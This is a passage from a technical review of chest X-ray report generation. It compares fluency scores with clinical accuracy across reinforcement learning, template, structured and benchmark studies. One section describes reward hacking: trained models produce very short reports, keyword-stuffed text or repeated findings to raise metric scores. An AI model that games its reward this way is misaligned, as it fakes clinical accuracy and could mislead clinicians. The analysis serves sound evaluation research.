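The program trained on shared words reported disease with better precision and recall. It improved more than the program trained on a clinical reward.

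A score such as BLEU can be a decent way to choose between two drafts from the same program even if it is a bad way to compare two programs. As the earlier sections showed, a meaningless list of frequent words could outscore real programs on BLEU. Within a GRPO group, however, one program writes several reports about one patient in much the same style. They all contain the stock phrases, so those phrases don't affect which report scores higher. The differences in score depend largely on whether a report says "small left pleural effusion" when the radiologist did.

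Guo and colleagues checked this by sampling four reports for each of 2,130 validation X-rays. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and clinical F1 agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report was better or worse than the average for its X-ray. The same report scored highest on both metrics for 61.9% of X-rays, compared with about 25% by chance. After training, these figures rose to 80.5% and 78.2%. Some of that increase may be trivial, because training tends to make the sampled reports more alike, and identical reports tie on both metrics.

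Metrics other than BLEU-4 also had some influence on the result. At regular intervals, Guo and colleagues reset the program to the version with the best validation score, which combined fluency metrics with RadGraph F1. A version that raised BLEU-4 but worsened the clinical content would have been less likely to be kept.

They also tried clinical F1 from the CheXpert labeler as the reward, and training collapsed early every time. The score varied too much between reports for the same patient. Many patients have only one or two positive labels, so a single word can move a report's F1 from 0 to 1.

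The missing row makes it impossible to know whether the CIDEr reward of 2019 also improved clinical accuracy. It may well have done less, because the older method compared only one random report with the default and the programs were weaker. Reinforcement learning can only promote what the program already writes now and then, so if none of its drafts mentions fractures, rewards won't make it start mentioning them.

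### When clinical training does cost something

In recent work, training for clinical accuracy harms the language less than it did in 2019, and the harm depends on the training method as well as the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescored many programs under the same protocol in *HERO*. Their own program writes its findings as free text, followed by a list of disease labels. They trained it with nine rewards, which cover the quality of the text, the correctness of the labels and the agreement between the two. Each reward is applied to the part of the output it concerns.

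They also tried the same rewards with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO works from pairs of reports, in which a judge or score has marked one as better, and raises the probability of the better report relative to the worse one. In its usual form the program does not write new reports as training goes on. The results on MIMIC-CXR, with F1 calculated over 14 classes and uncertain labels left out, were:

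| Training | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.110 | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.519 | 0.377 |
| HERO | 0.102 | 0.340 | 0.334 | 0.574 | 0.413 |
| DPO with HERO's rewards | 0.073 | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.532 | 0.417 |
| DPO with GREEN | 0.061 | 0.231 | 0.243 | 0.473 | 0.338 |

HERO gained 0.055 in micro F1 and lost 0.008 on both BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, while METEOR rose. If this is a trade-off, the loss in language scores is small compared with the gain in accuracy.

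When DPO used the same rewards as HERO, BLEU-4 fell by a third compared with ordinary training, and only 36% of the program's answers contained a label list that software could read. Because the rewards were the same, the clinical goal can't be the whole reason for the damage. With GREEN, a clinical metric, as the judge, DPO produced the highest GREEN score in the comparison (0.568 against 0.482 for ordinary training), but the lowest BLEU-4 and clinical micro F1 of these four methods.

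### Combining several rewards

If each score has its own weakness, a program should find it harder to exploit several at once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, built UniRG-CXR on this idea. (This is a Microsoft team, separate from the Liu and colleagues of 2019.) Training has two steps. The reward in the first is:

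0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × agreement on the 14 classes + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

The second step adds half of 1 / (errors + 1) to the reward. CheXprompt, a metric that uses a language model, counts the clinical errors. Correcting the only error in a report raises the fraction from 0.5 to 1, while going from five errors to four raises it from 0.17 to 0.20. Correcting an error therefore raises the reward most in reports that have few errors.

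The combined rewards gave more balanced gains than any single reward and the best RadCliQ score, while a version trained on BLEU alone did significantly worse on RadCliQ. That doesn't conflict with *REVA-PO*, where BLEU-4 did better than no reinforcement learning. The number of clinical errors fell steadily during training when the rewards included the error count, but fluctuated when they didn't. The finished program also beat earlier ones on measures of wording, including BLEU-2, so the clinical rewards did not visibly lower its fluency scores.

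Four radiologists then rated reports on images from CheXpert Plus, on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted errors:

| Program | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | Errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
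| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

UniRG-CXR did best in every column, though its lead over GPT-5 in total errors is slight. These are four different programs, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The radiologists also rated completeness, but not how well the reports read, so the evidence that the language did not get worse still comes from overlap scores.

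### Gaming the reward

Training raises the reward by whatever route is easiest, even if that defeats the reward's purpose. When Gundersen and colleagues used RadGraph F1 as the reward, the generated reports shrank to 93 characters. A short report can include a few terms that are almost sure to match and leave out any that might not.

A model can also raise its RadGraph F1 score by filling the report with clinical terms. Guo and colleagues give an example that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no". For a patient with a normal X-ray, this text scores 0.750 on RadGraph F1, while a readable and correct report scores 0.500. On BLEU, which also depends on word order, the readable report scores 0.167 and the jumbled one 0.029.

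That helps explain why the RadGraph reward did so little harm in *REVA-PO*, if that run had the same safeguards as the main one. A version that started writing jumbled text would have lost points on the fluency part of the validation score, and the next reset would have discarded it. The penalty for drifting from the starting program also helps. When Guo and colleagues removed it, the rewards fell towards zero early in training. The penalty isn't always necessary, since Liu, Zhang and colleagues left it out of their first step and restored it only when they added the error count.

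GREEN favours longer reports, whereas RadGraph F1 favours shorter ones. GREEN's score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. A report with three matches and two errors scores 0.60. If it states the three correct findings twice and the judge counts them again, the score rises to six out of eight, or 0.75, with the same two errors. *CheXalign* (2024) describes preference training with GREEN as the judge and no human feedback. According to Corbière and colleagues, this training rewarded reports that were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

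The repetition appeared in programs that were still improving. A radiologist marked up sample reports from before and after the training. In one case, the original report missed small effusions on both sides, and the versions trained with GREEN and BERTScore made no such errors. But the GREEN version from one program included "no overt edema" twice, and the BERTScore version repeated "no pneumothorax". In another case, training with GREEN led to identical sentences, while the BERTScore versions avoided the repetition but contained errors. These few reports are probably the most direct evidence that training for clinical accuracy can make the writing worse in a way any reader would notice.

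Fluency scores don't reliably reflect repetition. Liu and colleagues' 2019 program produced duplicate sentences, which they deleted before scoring. This made the reports easier to read but slightly lowered their fluency scores.

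## Does it help to detect the findings first and write afterwards?

Another way to make reports more accurate is to have one part of the program detect the findings and another put them into words. This usually raises clinical F1. Fluency scores may rise or fall, depending on how closely the wording matches the way radiologists usually write.

### Twenty-six fixed sentences

*Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest design of this kind, CNN-TRG. An image classifier marks each of the 14 classes except "No Finding" as present or absent. Each of these 13 classes has two fixed sentences, such as "Heart size is normal" and "The heart is enlarged". The program selects the sentence that matches each result and joins the selected sentences into a report.

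BLEU in this table is the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4:

| Program | BLEU, IU X-ray | ROUGE-L, IU X-ray | Macro F1, IU X-ray | BLEU, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | Macro F1, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant normal report | 0.297 | 0.366 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.201 | 0.021 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.220 | 0.301 | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.320 |
| CoAtt | 0.231 | 0.316 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.252 | 0.201 |
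| CNN-LSTM-att | 0.202 | 0.319 | 0.140 | 0.103 | 0.244 | 0.308 |
| R2Gen | – | – | – | 0.205 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| Lovelace and Mortazavi | – | – | – | 0.257 | 0.318 | 0.228 |
| CNN-TRG, one sentence per class | 0.167 | 0.282 | 0.239 | 0.080 | 0.151 | 0.428 |
| CNN-TRG, grouped sentences | 0.273 | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.094 | 0.185 | 0.428 |

CNN-TRG with one sentence per class has the lowest fluency scores in the table, but it ties with its grouped version for the highest F1 on both datasets. The scores for R2Gen and for Lovelace and Mortazavi come from their own papers, so they are only roughly comparable with CNN-TRG's. R2Gen's 0.276 is probably not a macro average. Jin, Che and colleagues (2023) list the same number as an example-based score in *PromptMRG*, and they got a macro F1 of only 0.151 when they scored R2Gen themselves.

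CNN-LSTM-att is a fairer comparison. Pino and colleagues built it on CNN-TRG's image network, which they left unchanged while they trained a decoder to write word by word. On MIMIC-CXR the two programs have almost the same precision (0.378 for CNN-LSTM-att and 0.381 for CNN-TRG), but recall is 0.297 for CNN-LSTM-att and 0.531 for CNN-TRG, which uses fixed sentences. The image network had therefore detected many findings that the decoder left out. The test favours CNN-TRG somewhat, because its classifier was trained on the same kind of labels that clinical F1 counts.

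Pino and colleagues then changed only the wording. In the grouped version, if the classifier finds nothing wrong with the lungs, the program writes "The lungs are clear" instead of denying each lung disease. On IU X-ray this raised BLEU from 0.167 to 0.273 and CIDEr-D from 0.030 to 0.249. The diagnoses were the same, so F1 did not change. The first version had scored lower on fluency because radiologists seldom use its phrasing.

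### Handing the findings to a text generator

A program can also detect the findings first and then write about them freely. Dalla Serra, Clackett and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Generation of Radiology Reports using Knowledge-Grounded Extraction of Entities and Relations*, pass the findings to the writing step as triples. A triple links two terms by a relation, such as "opacity, located at, base" or "effusion, status, absent".

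To get training data, the researchers used existing software to extract triples from the findings sections of radiologists' reports, and merged synonyms such as "fluid overload" and "pulmonary oedema". They then trained one Transformer to produce triples from the image and the stated reason for the examination, and a second to write the report from the triples, with or without the image.

The second Transformer trains on correct triples, but in use it receives the first one's output, which has an F1 of only 0.307 against the correct triples. A program that has learned to trust its triples completely will repeat their mistakes. In one version, Dalla Serra and colleagues therefore hid a random 40% of the triples during training, so that the program had to keep consulting the image. The results on MIMIC-CXR were:

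| Version | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, from image to report | 0.106 | 0.280 | 0.373 | 0.330 | 0.334 |
| Two steps, writing from triples only | 0.122 | 0.311 | 0.454 | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Two steps, writing from triples and image | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.439 | 0.398 | 0.417 |
| The same, with 40% of triples hidden in training | 0.136 | 0.313 | 0.428 | 0.459 | 0.443 |
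| Writing from the correct triples | 0.276 | 0.466 | 0.523 | 0.581 | 0.551 |

The two kinds of score rise together. Some of the gain may come from the reason for the examination, which the one-step program did not receive. The score in the last row, 0.551, is surprisingly low for a program with the right findings. One likely reason is that the MIMIC-CXR labels mostly describe the impression, while the triples come from the findings section.

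Two junior doctors also compared 60 reports from the one-step program and 60 from the two-step program with the radiologists' originals. The two-step reports had fewer errors overall (184, against 240 for the one-step reports), including fewer invented findings (66 against 101) and fewer omissions (86 against 103). Grammatical errors were rare in both sets, with three in the one-step reports and one in the two-step reports.

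PromptMRG, the program of Jin and colleagues, passes a much shorter message. They had noticed that an ordinary disease classifier scored higher on clinical F1 than most of the report generators published in 2023. They therefore added a classifier that marks each disease as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. The program converts each answer into a special token and puts these tokens before the report, where the decoder can refer to them as it writes every word. F1 in this table is example-based:

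| Version, on MIMIC-CXR | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis tokens | 0.116 | 0.158 | 0.272 | 0.430 | 0.368 | 0.370 |
| With diagnosis tokens | 0.106 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.487 | 0.461 | 0.444 |
| Full PromptMRG | 0.112 | 0.157 | 0.268 | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.476 |

The tokens raised F1 by 0.074 and lowered all three fluency scores. To find out why, Jin and colleagues took ten of the most frequent phrases in the training reports, each four to seven words long, and counted them in the generated text. The version without tokens used these phrases about twice as often, although both versions wrote about 60 words per report. A decoder with little information about the patient seems to use more stock phrases, and these match the reference often enough to raise its fluency scores. On IU X-ray, where the generated reports are shorter, the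 difference in phrasing was not prominent.

The decoder did better when given the classifier's diagnoses than when given the image features behind them. Writing the diagnoses as words ("Pneumonia: Positive") gave an F1 of 0.446, close to the 0.451 for tokens in the same comparison. Supplying the image features instead gave 0.357, slightly worse than supplying nothing, so the decoder could not work out the diagnoses from those features.

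A separate classifier also makes it easier to correct for the rarity of some diseases, because it has a separate output for each disease, whereas a decoder only learns which words are likely. The full PromptMRG adjusts the classifier's training so that it learns more from diseases it still recognises poorly, which mainly raises recall. It also looks up reports of similar patients to help the classifier. Three years later, *Graph-Augmented Topological Internalization with Dual-Stream Classifiers for Medical Report Generation* still calls the precision of such prompts a critical bottleneck, because real clinical data contain few examples of some diseases.

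### Writing region by region

RGRG divides the work by anatomy. An object detector locates 29 regions of the chest, and a classifier selects the ones worth describing. A language model then writes a sentence or two about each selected region, independently of the others. When two sentences are too similar, the program keeps only the longer one.

Tanida and colleagues compared RGRG with CvT2DistilGPT2, which writes from the whole image. RGRG had a higher example-based F1 (0.447 against 0.384), a similar BLEU-4 (0.126 against 0.124) and a lower ROUGE-L (0.264 against 0.285), though the two models were tested on different sets of patients. They attribute the low ROUGE-L to RGRG's region classifier, which tends to select more regions than the radiologist described.

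Some of the extra sentences are also wrong. Of the ten programs that Corbière and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CXR, RGRG had the fourth-highest recall for significant findings but made the third-most unsupported claims, so it did worse than the normal template.

A single region is often too small a unit for a sentence. "The lungs are clear", for instance, covers both lungs. In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 85.2% of the region sets linked to statements in the training data contain two or more regions. RGRG produced about 2.6 times as many pieces of text as the reference reports required. The paper's program, RadCarve, first predicts which regions belong together and then writes one text per group, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

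They tested RadCarve and RGRG on the same images, and also retrained RadCarve to describe one region at a time:

| Program | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGRG | 0.127 | 0.264 | 0.497 |
| RadCarve | 0.131 | 0.268 | 0.534 |
| RadCarve, one region at a time | 0.115 | 0.266 | 0.461 |

With single regions, the rate of exact duplicate sentences rose from 0.139 to 0.310. Recall fell from 0.507 to 0.393, while precision hardly changed. In this experiment, splitting the evidence led to omissions rather than invented findings, so RGRG's unsupported claims probably come more from which regions it selects.

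*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIVE, a model that inspects selected regions and writes an interpretation of each before it writes the report. On MIMIC-CXR, ARIVE reached a micro F1 of 0.603 over 14 classes, compared with 0.556 for the best of six other models. It did not have the best BLEU-4, METEOR or ROUGE-L scores.

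The inspection step by itself explains little of that lead. Training on reports alone gave a micro F1 of 0.537, and adding the inspection raised it to 0.550. The rest of the gain came with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct regions and findings. GREEN fell from 0.335 to 0.320 with the inspection, then rose to 0.360 after reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the rewards but without the inspection, so the inspection may still have made the rewards more effective.

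### Structured reports

Some recent programs write structured reports instead of continuous prose. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, used GPT-4 to rewrite the reports in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus in a fixed format. The findings appear as bullet points under up to eight headings, such as "Pleura", and the impression is a numbered list with the most important item first. A fixed format removes much of the variation in style that makes reports hard to compare. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) adds that staff can copy such a report into the hospital's reporting system with few edits.

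A structured report can score much lower on fluency metrics if the reference is in prose. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) prints the same normal findings in both formats. One version has "LUNGS: Well expanded and clear" and the other has "The lungs are well expanded and clear", and the remaining sentences differ in much the same way. With punctuation and capitals removed, the structured version gets a BLEU-4 of 0.30 against the prose. That is lower than the 0.43 for Candidate A in the earlier made-up case, which denied both of the patient's diseases.

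The two kinds of score can also disagree when both reports are structured. Delbrouck and colleagues tested several models on structured impressions, with F1 over 55 detailed labels. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert-Plus | 14.84 | 28.01 | 46.48 |
| MAIRA-2 | 8.12 | 27.82 | 50.36 |
| CheXagent | 6.95 | 27.18 | 50.63 |

A program can also lose most of its score by listing the right findings in a different order. The BLEU score of the CheXpert-Plus model fell from 14.84 to 3.78 when each item was compared only with the item in the same position on the other list.

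### Confident mistakes and missing classes

If the detector is wrong, the report will usually be wrong too, and the reader can't tell from the wording. CNN-TRG writes "There is pneumothorax" with the same certainty every time, but its average precision on MIMIC-CXR is 0.381, so for a typical class most of the abnormalities it asserts are absent from the radiologist's report.

Showing the intermediate steps may help a reader catch such errors. A radiologist checked 100 ARIVE reports against the X-rays and found clinically significant errors in 8. Two weeks later, the same radiologist checked them again with ARIVE's interpretations visible and found errors in those 8 and in 3 more. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The radiologist might have found some of the extra errors on a second reading even without the interpretations.

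But interpretations can agree with the report and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues used a language model to compare ARIVE's interpretations with its reports, and found that the interpretations fully supported 95.8% of the reports' claims. In one case shown in the paper, ARIVE wrote that a feeding tube ended in the stomach, while the radiologist had written that the tip was out of view.

Another weakness of a fixed list of classes is that the system cannot report findings outside it. In an example from Pino and colleagues, the radiologist reported a mildly enlarged heart and a raised left hemidiaphragm (the left half of the muscle under the lungs). CNN-TRG reported the enlarged heart but had no sentence for the diaphragm, a gap that a better classifier would not fix.

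Jin and colleagues partly filled the gap by adding classes for the aorta, the bones and spine, the hemidiaphragm, and lung volume. F1 rose only from 0.444 to 0.451, but that score covers the usual 14 classes and doesn't directly measure the four new ones. Lists of regions have gaps too. For example, RGRG does not cover surgical clips, because they don't belong to any one anatomical region.

### What free text can express

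Radiologists often need to report more than whether a finding is present. In one IU X-ray report, the radiologist describes hazy changes in both lungs as "concerning for interstitial edema or infection". CNN-TRG has to mark edema and pneumonia separately as present or absent, so its reports can't convey that one appearance has two possible explanations, or that the heart is only "mildly" enlarged.

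A classifier's probabilities can guide some of the hedging in a report. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) gives them to a language model and tells it to state a finding confidently above 70%, express uncertainty between 50% and 70%, and leave it out below 50%. This only works if the probabilities are accurate, and the report would still omit an effusion with a 40% probability. However, a hospital that worries more about missed effusions could lower the cutoff, which is much harder with a program that searches for the most probable text.

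Structured data can also record more than yes or no. Delbrouck and colleagues' labels include "uncertain", so they can mark a consolidation as present and both edema and pneumonia as possible causes. In *S-RRG-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that records severity, probability and location for each disease. They object to fixed-sentence templates because these often leave out important clinical details. A system can therefore record uncertainty and severity without free text if its detector reports more than presence or absence.

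Comparisons with earlier images are harder to keep. Dalla Serra and colleagues replaced triples such as "unchanged effusion" with "effusion present", and Delbrouck and colleagues' format excludes comparisons. Free text allows them, but a program without the earlier image has no basis for making them. PromptMRG wrote "no relevant change" about a patient who had received a feeding tube since the last X-ray.

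## How do published models compare on fluency and clinical F1?

When one team trains and scores many models in the same way, the models with higher fluency scores usually have a higher clinical F1 too. In the largest comparison of this kind, with 30 models on CheXpert Plus, the rank correlation between BLEU-4 and F1 is 0.71. However, the best F1 is only about 0.34, and one model ranks near the bottom on BLEU-4 but near the top on F1. Scores from separate papers are much harder to compare, because "clinical F1 on MIMIC-CXR" can refer to many different measurements.

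### Why scores from different papers don't line up

One set of generated reports has several correct F1 scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, print four of them for their model CoGaze on MIMIC-CXR:

| Classes counted | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.525 | 0.388 |
| The five common ones | 0.571 | 0.495 |

The highest score is almost one and a half times the lowest.

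Many researchers don't say which average they used for clinical F1. Wang and colleagues list the scores of 12 models on MIMIC-CXR and mark the averaging method as unclear for six of them. They list a macro F1 of 0.340 for MambaXray-VL-L, while Liu and colleagues, who developed CheXLoc, list a micro F1 of 0.505 for the same model. Both numbers may well be right, since they are different averages.

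Some published F1 scores are labelled wrongly. Readers can check a micro F1 by recalculating it from the precision and recall printed beside it. The CheXLoc paper labels all 13 of its F1 scores as micro, but five don't match the recalculated values. For example, PromptMRG's precision of 0.501 and recall of 0.509 give a micro F1 of 0.505, but the table lists 0.476, which is PromptMRG's example-based score. In the list by Wang and colleagues, TGRRG's F1 of 0.359 is higher than both its precision (0.339) and its recall (0.357), which should not be possible with any of the three averages.

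Papers also use different label extractors. Wang and colleagues used the CheXpert labeler, while the CheXLoc and CoGaze teams used CheXbert. Papers differ, too, on whether they count "uncertain" as positive.

Even "the MIMIC-CXR test set" differs between papers. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists results from test sets of 398, 1,000, 1,624, 2,461 and 2,733 studies. Tanida and colleagues tested RGRG on 32,711 images because they used the split of a related dataset, Chest ImaGenome.

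Fluency scores also depend on whether the code shortens the reference report before scoring. Wang and colleagues found that some published code cuts off long references. Suppose a model's report is 100 words long and the radiologist's is 130. Against the full reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 130/100), or 0.74. If the code first cuts the reference to 100 words, there is no penalty.

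Some teams join the impression to the findings section and score against both. The R2GenGPT paper does this and reports a BLEU-4 of 0.134 on MIMIC-CXR, while Wang and colleagues got 0.125 for the same model with findings alone. That difference of 0.009 is larger than many of the improvements papers report.

Programs also receive different information. When the CoGaze team withheld the patient's history and the reason for the examination, BLEU-2 fell 28%, from 0.290 to 0.210, while micro F1 fell only 5%, from 0.525 to 0.499. The clinical notes seem to help the program predict the radiologist's wording much more than they help it find disease.

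Finally, some comparison tables contain mistakes. The CheXLoc paper's MIMIC-CXR table gives AM-MRG a BLEU-4 of 0.109, a METEOR of 0.173 and a ROUGE-L of 0.282. Wang and colleagues measured those same scores for AM-MRG on a different dataset, CheXpert Plus. They also credit PromptMRG with the best METEOR on IU X-ray, 0.281, but its METEOR and ROUGE-L scores look swapped.

### The same model, scored twice

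Reruns give a sense of how much this matters. Microsoft released MAIRA-2's weights, so other teams could run it themselves. The table also includes PriorRG, an earlier model from the team that built CheXLoc.

| Model and collection | Scores from | BLEU-4 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, IU X-ray | Its own paper | 0.117 | 0.319 | 0.525 |
| MAIRA-2, IU X-ray | Mondal and colleagues | 0.043 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
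| MAIRA-2, MIMIC-CXR | Its own paper | 0.231 | 0.416 | 0.581 |
| MAIRA-2, MIMIC-CXR | Mondal and colleagues | 0.035 | 0.229 | 0.368 |
| MAIRA-2, MIMIC-CXR | Yang and colleagues | 0.034 | – | 0.526 |
| PriorRG, MIMIC-CXR | Its own paper | 0.175 | – | 0.511 |
| PriorRG, MIMIC-CXR | Yang and colleagues | 0.050 | – | 0.512 |

On IU X-ray, MAIRA-2's macro F1 was 41% lower in the rerun than in the original test, and its BLEU-4 was 63% lower. The two tests used nearly the same studies (3,306 in the original and 3,199 in the rerun), so the missing 3% is very unlikely to explain the drops.

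Mondal and colleagues suggest that MAIRA-2's results fell on MIMIC-CXR because they left out the patient's previous X-ray study, which the model normally receives. That may explain part of the fall, but it doesn't explain the fall on IU X-ray, where every examination belongs to a different patient. Yang and colleagues also gave MAIRA-2 only the current frontal image and measured a micro F1 of 0.526 on their MIMIC-CXR images, not far below the original 0.581.

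The very low F1 scores therefore probably come from something else in the rerun, such as the small test set of 398 studies or how the team prompted the model or prepared its text. Mondal and colleagues were comparing MAIRA-2 with their own model, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's model as carefully as their own.

When Yang and colleagues reran the models, F1 dropped far less than BLEU-4. PriorRG's micro F1 stayed within 0.001 of its original value, while its BLEU-4 fell by 71%. Such a close match in F1 is partly luck, since the test images were different.

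An experiment by Mondal and colleagues shows how easily BLEU-4 can fall when the diagnoses stay the same. They took 100 reports from their own model and had general language models rewrite them without seeing the X-rays:

| Version of the 100 reports | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 0.159 | 0.300 | 0.563 |
| Rearranged from the heart outwards (Llama-3-8B) | 0.071 | 0.273 | 0.568 |
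| Rearranged from the heart outwards (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.053 | 0.257 | 0.559 |
| Abnormal findings only (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.003 | 0.142 | 0.537 |

Rearranging the text cut BLEU-4 by more than half but did not change F1. Keeping only the abnormal findings reduced BLEU-4 almost to zero but lowered F1 by only 0.026. A model from another laboratory may therefore have a low BLEU-4 only because its reports follow a different house style.

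### Thirty models under one protocol

To remove these differences, Wang and colleagues built CXPMRG-Bench, which they first published in 2025 and have since expanded. They ran 30 earlier report generators on CheXpert Plus, with the findings section as the target and 11,562 examinations for testing. They scored every model against the full references and took the disease labels from the CheXpert labeler. These are 11 of the 30, in order of BLEU-4:

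| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaXray-VL-L (2025) | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.377 | 0.319 | 0.335 |
| AM-MRG (2026) | 0.109 | 0.282 | 0.396 | 0.318 | 0.336 |
| R2GenGPT (2023) | 0.101 | 0.266 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.260 |
| PromptMRG (2024) | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.258 | 0.265 | 0.281 |
| ORGan (2023) | 0.086 | 0.261 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.277 |
| R2Gen-Mamba (2025) | 0.085 | 0.248 | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.117 |
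| R2Gen (2020) | 0.081 | 0.246 | 0.318 | 0.200 | 0.181 |
| VLCI (2025) | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.341 | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| M2KT (2021) | 0.078 | 0.247 | 0.044 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| DDaTR (2025) | 0.057 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| R2GenRL (2022) | 0.035 | 0.186 | 0.193 | 0.229 | 0.196 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same models in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, apart from a small correction for ties:

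rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Across all 30 models, BLEU-4 correlates with clinical F1 at 0.71. ROUGE-L correlates with it at 0.66, after correcting one row in which the ROUGE-L and METEOR values appear to be swapped. Models whose reports share more words with the radiologists' reports therefore usually get more of the diseases right too.

One likely reason is that all these models were trained on the same hospital's reports. They write in much the same style, so their overlap scores differ partly because some mention the right findings more often.

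DDaTR is by far the largest exception. It ranks 27th on BLEU-4 and third on F1, and it accounts for 45% of the sum of d². Without it, the correlation would be 0.83. DDaTR and R2Gen have almost the same precision, 0.314 and 0.318, but R2Gen misses more disease despite its higher BLEU-4, with a recall of 0.200 compared with 0.317 for DDaTR.

The overall correlation also depends heavily on the weak models, which score poorly on every metric. Among the 12 models with the highest BLEU-4, the correlation is only about 0.38. Nine models have nearly the same BLEU-4, between 0.080 and 0.087, but their F1 ranges from 0.117 for R2Gen-Mamba to 0.277 for ORGan. BLEU-4 is useful for distinguishing a poor model from a good one trained on the same reports, but it is not much help in choosing between two good ones.

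M2KT's recall is 0.142, almost exactly 2/14, which is the macro recall of a program that asserts the same two classes for every patient and never mentions the other twelve. Its precision and F1 also fit this explanation if one of the two classes is present in about 57% of the reference reports and the other in about 5%. A report that described tubes and an otherwise normal chest would produce two such classes, since devices don't rule out "No Finding". If this explanation is right, M2KT came within 0.003 of R2Gen's BLEU-4 with reports that gave nearly the same findings for every patient. MSAT, a model from 2022, has clinical scores nearly identical to M2KT's.

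Wang and colleagues don't state how they averaged F1 in the benchmark table. Most rows can't be micro averages, because their F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of their precision and recall, and the team labels its own MIMIC-CXR scores as macro. However, two rows do match the harmonic mean, and PromptMRG's F1 is again higher than both its precision and its recall. Without these three rows, the correlation is 0.69. XProNet (2022) and R2GenCSR (2026) also have the same score in six of seven columns and differ by 0.001 in the seventh, which would be very surprising for two different designs.

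AM-MRG, the best of the 30 models, is still far from reliable. Its macro precision of 0.396 means that, in an average class, about 60% of the positive labels in its reports have no match in the radiologist's. Its recall of 0.318 means that it reports about a third of the cases in an average class. Wang and colleagues' own new model, MambaXray-PRB-L, has nearly the same F1, at 0.338. AM-MRG is nevertheless a real improvement on R2Gen, with an F1 86% higher and a BLEU-4 35% higher.

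### Large models in the same benchmark

Wang and colleagues also tested 25 general or medical large models, using the framework of R2GenGPT. The correlation between BLEU-4 and F1 over these 25 is 0.79. A few examples:

| Model | Type | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Language only | 0.107 | 0.259 | 0.270 |
| Vicuna-V1.5 | Language only | 0.104 | 0.272 | 0.276 |
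| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical, with images | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.309 |
| UniRG-CXR | Medical, with images | 0.080 | 0.227 | 0.195 |
| InternLM | Language only | 0.063 | 0.207 | 0.284 |
| GPT2-Medium | Language only | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General, with images | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0.136 |

The 16 language-only models can't process an X-ray, so Wang and colleagues attached each one to an image encoder of the same design, which makes the comparison a useful test of the language model. F1 ranged from 0.165 for GPT2-Medium to 0.284 for InternLM, although these two models have the same BLEU-4. The choice of language model evidently affects which diseases get into the report.

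MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google with only about four billion parameters, has the highest F1 of the 25 models. UniRG-CXR's F1 is close to that of R2Gen, from 2020. This is harder to believe, because radiologists rated UniRG-CXR's reports on CheXpert Plus images above those of GPT-5, MedVersa and MedGemma. As with MAIRA-2, the score may reflect a setup its developers didn't choose. The table is better evidence about the models that Wang and colleagues trained for the task than about ready-made models.

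### The current leaders on MIMIC-CXR

MIMIC-CXR has no equally large comparison under one protocol. The closest are the tables of published results in the CheXLoc and CoGaze papers, which share several authors. The table below includes only models whose F1 passes the arithmetic test for a micro average, and leaves out AM-MRG because of the copied fluency scores. All scores except EGMA's come from the models' own papers.

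| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Micro F1, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
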